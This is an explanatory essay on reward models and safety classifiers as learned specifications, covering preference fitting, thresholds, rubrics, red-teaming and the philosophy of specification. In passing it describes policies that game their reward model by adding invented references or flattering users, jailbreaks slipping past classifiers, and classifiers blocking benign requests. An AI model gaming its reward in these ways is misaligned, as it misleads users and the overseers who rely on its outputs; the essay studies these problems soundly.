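# Learned reward models and classifiers as specifications: justification by generalization instead of formal semantics

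## Reward models, preference models and safety classifiers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and estimates, as a number, how good people would find the answer. A safety classifier is a similar network that estimates how likely text is to be harmful or forbidden. Companies that build AI systems use reward models to define what a system should do and safety classifiers to define what it must not do. They train both on examples judged by people or by other AI models following people's instructions.

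Reward models, preference models and safety classifiers learn their judgments from examples because nobody has managed to write the judgments down. Most people can recognise a helpful reply to a frightened patient, but they cannot define one as exactly as a programmer can define alphabetical order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the main training method, traces the method to such hard-to-specify problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave the name "reward modeling" to the general plan of learning a reward from a user's feedback and then optimising it. The number that a learned network returns has no formal definition to fix its meaning, as a formula of logic does. Anyone who relies on the number therefore has to argue from tests of how often it agrees with people on fresh cases and whether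 people who try to fool the network succeed.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. Comparisons are easier to make than grades. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Raters can also rank several answers at once. The developers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

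The network itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation at the end of the answer into a single number, the score r. To connect scores with comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater would choose A about 82% of the time. If the scores were equal, the predicted chance would be 50%.

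Training needs a measure of how wrong such a prediction was. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss in the example is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons, which in practice means raising the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass through the data because more passes risk overfitting, in which the network reproduces the particular comparisons it was trained on but does worse on new ones.

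Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. Zhao proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. An answer with a score of 2.0 may therefore be just the less bad of two bad answers. The pairs the raters saw also affect what the scores can distinguish. If every rejected answer was obviously bad, the network may learn to detect gross differences of format or refusal but not subtle falsehoods.

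"Preference model" is another name for a reward model. Lambert uses both terms for the same design, and the choice between them in papers is mostly a matter of habit.

### From a score to a decision

A safety classifier also returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold someone has chosen. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) checked the score against a threshold after every token (roughly every word), so the system could cut off an answer before it was finished. The system can make two kinds of error: blocking harmless text, called a false positive or false alarm, and letting harmful text through, called a false negative or miss.

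Take an invented case in which 10,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (misses) | Harmless, blocked (false alarms) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 495 | 9,405 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 9,890 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. No threshold eliminates both unless the scores completely separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the middle row, the system blocks only 1% of harmless requests, yet more than half of the requests it blocks (99 out of 189) are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. The classifier's recall, which is the share of harmful requests it catches, is 90% in that row. Recall means little by itself, since a system that blocks everything has a recall of 100%.

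Developers have to choose the threshold, because where it should lie depends on how bad each kind of error is, and the network has no information about that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's published account of how it tested the model, records one such decision. Because the model had become better at hacking, the company chose "a wider safety margin" in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some benign work. A developer can widen the margin by lowering a threshold or by labelling borderline requests as harmful in the training data.

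### Targets, gates and measures

The same network can be used as a target, which supplies the score that training increases; as a gate, which blocks inputs or outputs while a system is running; or as a measure, which scores the outputs of finished systems so that developers can compare them. These uses differ in how much the network's mistakes are exploited. Training against a target in effect searches for high-scoring outputs, whatever makes them score high. A gate has to withstand people who want to get past it. A measure's mistakes are exploited less, at least until developers start choosing systems by their scores.

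The standard way to train a language model against a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy, and the base policy is that model before any optimisation against the reward model. The base policy can usually follow instructions already, and the pairs of answers that raters compare usually come from it. During training, the policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers repeat this over thousands of batches of prompts or more.

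Left to itself, the loop can carry the policy a long way from anything the raters ever judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and maximise the average of

r(answer) − β · log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

where π(answer) is the probability of the answer under the current policy and π₀(answer) its probability under the base policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of moving.

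For a fixed prompt, Zhao derives the exact solution to this problem, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β). If the base policy produces the answers scored 2.0 and 0.5 half the time each, the best policy produces the higher-scoring one 57% of the time with β at 5, 82% with β at 1, and 95% with β at 0.5. An answer that the base policy could never produce stays at probability zero, however high its score. The penalty thus keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had data, but how near depends on β.

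Best-of-N selection uses the same scores but avoids the computation of further training, because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The base policy generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger selection. If the policy produces some odd kind of answer once in a hundred attempts on average, 100 samples will include at least one about 63% of the time. If the reward model scores that kind of answer highest, the user receives it.

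### Held-out tests and red-teaming

Developers set aside some of the human judgments before training and test the network on them afterwards. If they held out 1,000 comparisons and the network scores the rater's choice higher in 750, its held-out accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhao argues that because raw scores have no absolute meaning, one has to judge a reward model by this accuracy, by its calibration (whether predictions of 82% come true about 82% of the time) and by how systems behave after training on it. For a safety classifier, developers can use held-out examples to estimate the rates of false alarms and misses.

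Held-out cases usually resemble the training cases because both come from the same source. In red-teaming, people or AI models set up as attackers deliberately search for inputs on which a system or classifier fails. They often look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it has been trained to refuse. A test can combine held-out data with red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacker model that had generated none of the training data. This let the company check whether resistance to familiar attacks carried over to a new attacker.

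### How laboratories use these models in late 2026

In current training, laboratories use a program to score answers when a program can check them, as with sums or code that must pass certain tests. They use reward models for the rest, and the design of these models has been changing. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, the company no longer uses conventional single-number reward models for tasks that are hard to check. It uses data with written rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in text about an answer before scoring it. The model being trained grades its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves its answering and grading together. The company says this method gives robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations.

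A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum of the answer's scores on each criterion. For example, a rubric for a letter of complaint might give one point for staying under 200 words, one for including the order number and two for clearly asking for a refund. A letter that leaves out only the order number would earn three of the four points.

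*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with the method. The researchers took 402 prompts with an average of about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each, had one of Google's Gemini models grade the answers, and used the grades to train a small open model. On 81 prompts outside the training set, the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30. This probably overstates the improvement a little, because the researchers reported the best of ten checkpoints and chose it using those same 81 prompts.

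Rubrics are partly a return to written definitions, since anyone can read the criteria and object to them. But a network still has to judge whether, for example, a letter asks for something "clearly", and *Autorubric* describes such rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

It is also not settled whether graders that write out their reasons are better judges. Lambert finds that they tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests designed for reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public collection of human comparisons, reports training both kinds. The first attempt at a generative reward model failed, but training succeeded after a switch to a starting model that already reasoned before answering. DeepSeek's judgment comes from its own training pipeline, so it need not contradict Lambert's. Human comparisons also remain in use. Anthropic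 still engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Developers now use safety classifiers in layers. To screen cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1, Anthropic first runs all traffic through a probe, a light classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A separate language model trained as a classifier then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. If it is, on most interfaces an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability that the company concludes Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. This claim about what the public can do with the product rests on the behaviour of learned classifiers. OpenAI's account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar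 combination of trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers, including classifiers on activations, and detection of abuse after the fact.

OpenAI compares its models by their safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model's responses and actions stay within the company's safety policies. Anthropic had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions from a sample of cybersecurity traffic, then counted how many of them Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked, so the classifiers were evaluated against another learned model's labels. Such figures can shift when the graders change. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers generally should not compare its latest scores directly with those in older system cards.

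## What makes something a specification, and what formal semantics adds

A grader counts as a specification if the model, rather than the grader, has to be corrected when the two conflict. A company treats the grader as a specification when it retrains a model because of a low score, but not when it changes the grader because the scores look wrong.

*Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) bases its account of specification on this difference. Its example is the definition of the greatest common divisor: z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if it divides both and no larger number does. On its own, this definition is mathematics and is not about any program. It becomes a specification when someone gives it authority over a program. If the program then returns 3 for 12 and 18, when the right answer is 6, the programmer keeps the definition and repairs the program.

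Turner contrasts the programmer with a person who finds the same program on a piece of paper, runs it on several inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. For this person, the definition of greatest common divisor is a theory of the program. If an output doesn't match the definition, the person gives up the definition and leaves the program alone. The programmer uses the same definition and the same test of agreement, and differs only in correcting the program instead.

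The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Turner's earlier phrase for this authority, "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". *The Specification of 'Specification'* (Partridge and Galton, 1995) found no single agreed meaning of the word that survives close scrutiny. Turner's account suits learned networks because it does not require a specification to be written in any particular language. The encyclopedia's example, for a phone app that blocks calls from call centres, is a few lines of ordinary English about keeping a list of numbers and checking each incoming call against it. A neural network could also serve as a specification if people agreed to use it as the standard for correcting systems.

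### How a formula gets its meaning

A specification's authority determines which side must change in a disagreement. The specification also needs a meaning, which determines what counts as a disagreement. A formal specification gets its meaning from explicit rules. Wing, in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (1990), defines a formal specification language as a notation, a universe of objects, and a precise rule for which objects satisfy which expressions. Van Lamsweerde, in *Formal Specification* (2000), also requires rules of inference, which let people or programs derive consequences from the specification.

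Temporal logic, a family of languages for describing what happens over time, shows how this works. Take a lift and the formula

G(call → F arrive)

Here "call" is true whenever someone presses the button on a certain floor, and "arrive" is true whenever the lift opens its doors there. G means "at this moment and every later one", and F means "at this moment or some later one". So the formula requires that whenever someone calls the lift, it eventually arrives.

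A run of the lift is an endless sequence of moments, numbered from 0, with a record of what is true at each. Four rules decide whether the run satisfies the formula:

- "call" or "arrive" holds at a moment if the record lists it there.
- F φ holds at a moment if φ holds then or at some later moment.
- φ → ψ holds at a moment unless φ holds there and ψ does not.
- G φ holds at a moment if φ holds then and at every later moment.

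The run satisfies the formula if the whole formula holds at moment 0. The lift satisfies the formula if every run it could produce does.

Suppose someone calls the lift at moment 1, it arrives at moment 3, and nothing happens after that. At moment 1 "call" holds, and so does "F arrive", because the lift arrives at moment 3. At every other moment nobody is calling, so the arrow holds automatically. The run therefore satisfies the formula. If the lift never arrived, the arrow would fail at moment 1, so the whole formula would fail at moment 0. Two people who disagree about a run can check it against the rules line by line to find out who made the mistake.

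The rules determine whether a lift satisfies the formula, even when observation cannot settle the question. Someone who watches an unanswered call for an hour still does not know that the lift violates the formula, since the lift might still arrive. But if engineers can describe the lift as a finite set of states and transitions, a program called a model checker can search them for a run in which a call is never answered. People can also derive consequences from the formula alone, such as that if calls never stop coming, arrivals never stop either. Wing notes that a surprising consequence of this kind may mean the specification is wrong.

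### Conformance and adequacy

A lift that arrives a year after the call satisfies the formula, but if the building's owner wanted it within a minute, this specification fails to capture what the owner wanted. Verification checks conformance, which means that the system satisfies the specification as written or trained. Validation checks adequacy, which means that the specification captures what its authors intended.

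Formal semantics defines exactly what conforms to a specification, but it does not establish that the specification is adequate, meaning that it captures what was intended. This is partly because even the simplest terms need an interpretation that the logic does not supply. For example, someone has to decide whether "arrive" covers a lift that stops without opening its doors. Van Lamsweerde argues that explanations of such terms must be precise but can only be informal, since formalising them would introduce new terms that also needed explaining.

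The distinction between conformance and adequacy also applies to learned specifications. A classifier with a threshold passes or fails each text, and anyone with access to the network can run it to check a particular text, but nobody can check everything a system might write. A reward model has no pass mark. One could say that a policy conforms only if it exactly solves the penalised training problem, but real training runs are unlikely to reach that solution, so in practice conformance is a matter of degree. If raters liked flattery, a policy that flatters its users may conform very well to the reward model even though the model is an inadequate specification.

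### What a learned specification lacks

A trained network with fixed weights is precise, since it gives the same input the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. Wing counts any programming language with a well-defined formal semantics as a specification language, and a network is a program. The rule "a text is acceptable if this network scores it below 0.5" would therefore be a formal specification in Wing's sense.

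A learned classifier comes with no account of its score that is independent of the network. Suppose a classifier gives 0.73 to a question about mixing cleaning products, and the system blocks the question. The arithmetic inside the network shows how it produced 0.73, but not why 0.73 is the correct score or what would have made it incorrect. An engineer who says that the lift failed can point to the unanswered call, but anyone who says that the classifier failed has to consult people, or a written policy that people then interpret.

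Defining "harmful" as "whatever this network scores above 0.5" would mean that the network could never be wrong, and a jailbreak that got past it would be harmless by definition. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains more generally that an artefact cannot fix its own criterion of correctness, because a device whose function is simply what it does cannot malfunction. The entry quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined a programmer who wanted a machine's gears to slip, and for whom a machine that is broken for everyone else therefore works perfectly.

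Rapaport (2019) is more skeptical about semantics in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, a reply to Turner. He argues that people interpret one domain through another that they already understand, and that the second may need interpreting as well. This continues until they reach a domain that they understand through its own parts and the relations between them. On this view, formal semantics always depends on people understanding some other domain. That seems right, but the lift formula and the network still differ, because people understand a sequence of calls and arrivals well enough to stop there, and nobody understands a list of billions of weights in that way.

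Rapaport also observes that a program meant to compute one function may compute another and still be a perfectly good program, and that it may be impossible to tell which function was intended. Likewise, a reward model's weights determine what the network computes but not what it should compute.

Besides its semantics, a language for stating goals can be judged by how much it can express and how easily people can use it. Reward models do well on both. A network can rate any text for a quality such as tact, whereas a temporal logic formula could refer to tact only if someone supplied a proposition "tactful" and a way to tell when it was true. Reward models are also easy to use because a rater only has to pick the better of two answers.

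Reward models do badly on some of van Lamsweerde's criteria. He wants reasonably well-trained people to be able to read and check a specification, software tools to be able to analyse it, and a local change in the problem to need only a local change in the specification. Nobody can read a reward model the way they read a formula, and retraining it to score one kind of answer lower may shift its scores for others. Formal specifications can be hard to read too. Van Lamsweerde mentions a fairly simple property about the order of events that took six levels of nested operators to write in temporal logic, and he doubts that anyone can tell whether a specification that needs so much coding captures the intended property.

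### What a reward score does mean

A reward score has some meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

r(A) − r(B) = log( P(A is preferred to B) / P(B is preferred to A) )

A difference of 1.5 corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82%. The size of the unit is a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one, partly by setting a scale parameter to one. If the parameter were two, every difference would have to double to give the same predictions.

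The zero point is also a convention, and each prompt has its own, because only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the predicted preferences. Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt also leaves the ideal policy for the penalised training problem unchanged, because it multiplies each answer's weight e^(r/β) by the same factor, e^(c/β), which cancels when the weights are normalised into probabilities. The unit is the same for every prompt, so score differences can be compared across prompts, but the scores themselves cannot. Scores of 3.0 for a poem and 1.0 for a piece of medical advice therefore do not show that the poem is better.

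Even for a single prompt, the log-odds measure how reliably people prefer one answer to another, which may differ from how much better it is. If two essays differ by one typo, 99% of raters may choose the clean copy, which gives a score difference of 4.6. If one essay makes a far better but contested argument, perhaps 60% will choose it, which gives a difference of 0.4. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out conditions under which scores measure value. It assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, that each rater compares those values as distorted by a personal bias, and that the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution. The typo example breaks the last assumption because a rater's biases about two nearly identical essays mostly cancel out.

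When raters compare clips of behaviour, the score also depends on an assumption about how people judge them. Researchers have usually assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the larger sum, because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, yet most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones.

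They prove that if raters compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons would identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, but that this may not hold if raters compare clips by summed reward, for instance when each clip contains a single step. In a simple grid-world task, the regret model also predicted real people's choices better than the summed-reward model did. The reward that developers learn from comparisons therefore depends on their assumptions about how raters choose, as well as on the choices themselves.

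### When no set of scores fits

People's judgments may not fit the Bradley–Terry model at all. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, so the three differences add up to about 2.5. But for any scores whatever,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the observed log-odds add up to zero around every such cycle. Developers can still fit the model when they don't. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit here gives all three answers the same score, as if raters had no preference among them.

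*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, in general, the target of fitting is the pattern of preferences closest to the raters' actual pattern, among those the network's scores can represent. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, averaged over pairs of answers according to how often each pair appears in the data.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. These majorities don't form a cycle, but scores that matched the first two figures would imply that 94% prefer A to C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 72.5% for each of the first two pairs and 87.5% for A over C, which preserves the order but gets every probability wrong. With many more comparisons of A with C, the prediction for that pair would improve and the other two would get worse.

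A reward model can also rank answers in an unexpected order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a result for the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a network that can give each answer any score. In that case, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory that gives the chance that a rater prefers the answer to another candidate picked at random. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival with 55% of the vote, so its Borda score is 55%. Answer B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, which averages 72.5%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

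Developers often replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that the reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests each one wins, which is known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. In the example, this puts A first. Both rankings are calculated correctly, but the developer has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

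The choice of candidates also matters. If the sample contains nine near-identical versions of A, and raters choose at random between those versions, each has a Borda score of 51% and B drops to 50.5%, so A now ranks above B even though no rater's preferences have changed.

Even if the model fit the data perfectly, we would not know from the fit alone what its scores measure. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds whenever the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources. Some developers deliberately set this up, using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. If the good source is a strong language model and the bad source a weak one, the score measures how much the answer resembles the strong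 model's output.

Raters' habits can also affect the scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers raters who notice only part of the difference in quality between two answers and otherwise rely on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats or short replies. Suppose A is better by 0.5, but hurried raters register only half of that, and their preference for short replies favours B by 0.6. The comparisons will then put B ahead by 0.35. A consistent preference for brevity adds up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, so the scores can fit perfectly while the reward model learns to reward brevity. Without further restrictions, comparisons alone cannot separate the raters' considered judgment from their attention and their defaults.

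### When the network and its authors disagree

Turner's test can be applied to a learned network by asking what people change when they disagree with it. Suppose a company freezes a reward model and trains a policy against it for a week. On the second day, an engineer finds a high-scoring answer smug, but the run continues and the algorithm keeps making such answers more probable. Until someone stops the run, the reward model is the specification, because the engineer's opinion has no effect on the policy.

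Later the engineer discovers that the policy adds invented references to its answers because they raise the score. The company collects new comparisons in which raters mark such answers down, and retrains the reward model. The policy had done what the reward model rewarded, but the company treated the reward model as a false theory of what people want and corrected it.

Turner's account allows for this. Software developers start with a theory of what their clients want, test it in interviews and revise it. Once the theory is stable, they adopt it as the specification. Turner, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, says it has then been "hardened into a rule". Turner accepts that developers may switch between testing the theory and treating it as a rule throughout a project. A company that retrains its reward model between runs does the same.

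People take both attitudes toward a deployed classifier with an appeal process. Suppose the classifier blocks a chemistry teacher's question, the teacher appeals, and a reviewer releases it. The classifier controls which requests get through, but the reviewer can overrule it. The reviewer's authority over the classifier is limited if the company only releases that one question, because the classifier will block the next teacher who asks the same thing. Appeals also bring false alarms to light but not misses, because an attacker whose harmful request got through has no reason to appeal. Those misses usually stand unless someone looks for them.

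Cases like these suggest that a revisable reward model was never the specification. On this view, the specification is what the developers intend, and the network is evidence about it, as an opinion poll is evidence about what voters think. This explains why people say a classifier made a mistake, and it suits a score that developers estimate from a sample of judgments under assumptions that may be false. Some researchers regard learned rewards only as aids to training a policy.

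An engineer's intentions cannot serve as a specification by themselves, because the training algorithm has access only to the scores. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a similar problem for theories that place a device's function entirely in its designer's head, since they do not explain how the function constrains the device. Being open to revision does not disqualify a specification. The current entry notes that people revise ordinary specifications when they turn out to be too expensive, physically impossible or untrue to what the client wanted. But an author who retrains a network has to test it again to find out what changed, whereas a change to a formula is visible in the formula itself.

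A reward model is probably best described as both a specification for the policy and a theory about the people whose judgments it is meant to capture. The tests that developers run make sense only if both descriptions are true. Developers check the model against held-out comparisons and count disagreements with raters as the model's errors, then use it as the standard for training the policy. If the model were correct by definition, any rater who disagreed with it would be wrong, and there would be no point in checking it.

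## The argument for learning a specification

A reward model's agreement with past judgments does not by itself entitle developers to use it as the standard for new answers. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. Some properties that people want a system to have cannot be stated adequately in a formal language.
2. A trained network can reproduce the human judgments that express those properties.
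3. Held-out tests and red-teaming measure how closely the network agrees with those judgments.
4. The measured agreement extends to the cases the network will meet in use.

Therefore the network is adequate as a specification for that use, even though nobody has given its scores a formal semantics.

The numbered form is a reconstruction, but Leike and colleagues supply most of its parts. One of the two assumptions behind their plan for reward modeling is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They note in support that most people manage to learn what others want, and that networks already learn fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. They add that some intentions may have no simple, crisp formalisation, in which case a specification would have to be learned.

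Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, so raters can judge work they could not do themselves. They note that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but holds again if the system also has to explain its answer. When a task is too big for one person to judge, they propose using systems trained on narrower tasks to help. For example, a user judging a fantasy novel might rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate.

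The fourth premise is a condition in their paper. They expect to learn the correct reward function if they can provide the right data and "the reward model generalizes correctly". They also show that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, since one could reward the agent for as long as its history stays acceptable. But this does not show that a network could learn that function from a practical amount of data.

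Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model should be accurate even in situations the agent has never visited, but machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data. They know of no principled solution, and suggest widening the training data or handing unfamiliar cases to a person.

The condition is hardest to meet when a policy is trained to maximize the network's score, because the policy may find high-scoring answers unlike any in the tests.

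Atari games allow a direct check of the second premise because the true score is known. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison of learned rewards with true scores in nine games. The two agreed well in some games, including Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye. Outside games, developers rarely have a true score to compare with.

### Difficult or impossible to formalise?

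Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example of a property that is hard to formalise. A network that steers a car from camera images should slow the car down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. Stating this requirement in terms of the network's inputs would mean describing, pixel by pixel, every image that contains a stop sign, whatever the sign's position, angle or colour. Xie and colleagues call this extremely difficult, if not impossible. They add that anyone who had such a description could program a sign detector from it and would not need machine learning.

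They propose training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and using it inside an otherwise ordinary logical rule for the steering network, f:

if g(image) = "yes", then f(image) = "decelerate"

The rule is useful only if g is adequate. To avoid systematic errors, they advise training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different design.

The point about sign detectors shows that nobody has a pixel-level description, which is weaker than showing that none could exist. In fact, another result in the same paper rules out the strongest reading of the first premise. Xie and colleagues show how to translate a trained network into a logical formula by giving each neuron a variable and stating how its value depends on the neurons before it. Suppose a neuron receives a and b with weights 2 and −1, and outputs zero whenever the weighted sum is negative. Its output x then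 satisfies

(2a − b ≤ 0 → x = 0) and (2a − b > 0 → x = 2a − b)

If a is 3 and b is 4, x is 2. If a is 1 and b is 4, x is 0. Joining the formulas for all the neurons gives a single formula that holds exactly when every variable has the value the network computes.

If a network can reproduce people's judgments about stop signs, then writing out the network gives a formula that reproduces them too. Anyone who accepts the second premise therefore has to give up the claim that formalisation is strictly impossible. The argument requires only that nobody can write an adequate formula without learning it from examples, and that nobody can read the learned formula to check whether it captures what they meant.

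The difficulty also depends on which part of a system one tries to specify. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, agree that specifying a learned component is hard, and perhaps impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test. But they think it may also be unnecessary, because engineers can specify the whole system instead. For a self-driving car, they suggest requiring a minimum distance from any object while the car is moving, which doesn't refer to any learned component. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, takes this approach to perception networks. In a simulator, the stop sign's position is part of the program's data, so another program can check whether the car stopped in time without having to define a stop sign in terms of pixels.

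Specifying end-to-end behaviour works well for cars because distance is a physical quantity, although a real car still depends on its sensors to measure it. It helps less with a chatbot, whose end-to-end behaviour is a conversation, because "gives no harmful advice" is already a requirement on the whole conversation. Developers can formalise some effects of an AI agent's actions, such as whether it deleted a file, but not whether its advice to a grieving customer was kind.

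### Formalising part of the specification

The argument does not require developers to learn the whole specification. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises making a task checkable by program wherever possible. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, and a policy cannot raise that score through flattery. The guide counts retrieval and grounding (whether the sources support the answer) as checkable, along with mathematics and code.

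Developers can also check different parts of a single request in different ways. Suppose a user asks for exactly five hotels and a recommendation for a nervous traveller. A program can count the hotels, but a person or a model has to judge the recommendation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that uses code to check explicit constraints, such as length, keywords, formatting and counts, and combines the results with rubric-based scores and an overall score.

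How developers combine rules and learned reward models then matters a lot. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) keeps them separate, using a rule when a response is verifiable and a learned reward model when it is open-ended. Adding the two scores is riskier, because a response that fails a pass-or-fail check can outscore one that passes. If the check counts for 10% of the total and the learned score for 90%, a response that fails the check but has a learned score of 0.95 gets 0.855, while one that passes with a learned score of 0.80 gets 0.82.

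*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) mixed the rule's verdicts directly with the learned scores, giving the rule a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. None of these mixtures worked well, and such mixing often made training unstable. Anchoring the learned scores to the rule's verdicts worked better.

If the system rejects every response that fails a formal check, an error in the learned score cannot override the check. The argument for learning then has to cover only the properties the check leaves out, such as kindness and good judgment. This makes the first premise more plausible, but it doesn't show that a network has learned those properties.

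### Justification by reliability

The remaining premises justify the network by how well it performs. This resembles reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A lucky cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another, but if a reliable machine made today's good cup, the drinker can expect that tomorrow's will probably be good too, without knowing how the machine works.

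Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Their "computational reliabilism" holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. By the same reasoning, a moderator could be justified in believing that a message is harmful because a reliable classifier flagged it.

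This differs from justification by meaning because the moderator can cite only the classifier's reliability, not a rule for what its score means. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people defeasible reasons (ones that later evidence can overturn) to act on a system's outputs. Such reasons suit a reward model that developers expect to revise.

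However, a good record is not quite the same as reliability. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025), which extends the theory to machine learning, treats reliability as a propensity to be right in most cases. It adopts the philosopher William Alston's description of a reliable instrument as one that would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, if they occurred. Calling a network reliable in this sense already assumes that its performance extends to new cases in that range. Reliabilism therefore cannot be used to prove the fourth premise, though it explains why the premise would matter if it were true.

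The range may also be narrower than users expect. Durán discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' best diagnoses.

Traditional reliabilists do not require people to show that a process is reliable, as long as it is. That would not help a company decide whether to release a classifier. Durán and Formanek therefore ask researchers to give reasons for trusting their methods. They name four sources of reliability:

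- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

These sources have to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. For a reward model, the chain might run from the network to the test set, then to the raters, then to the instructions the raters were given.

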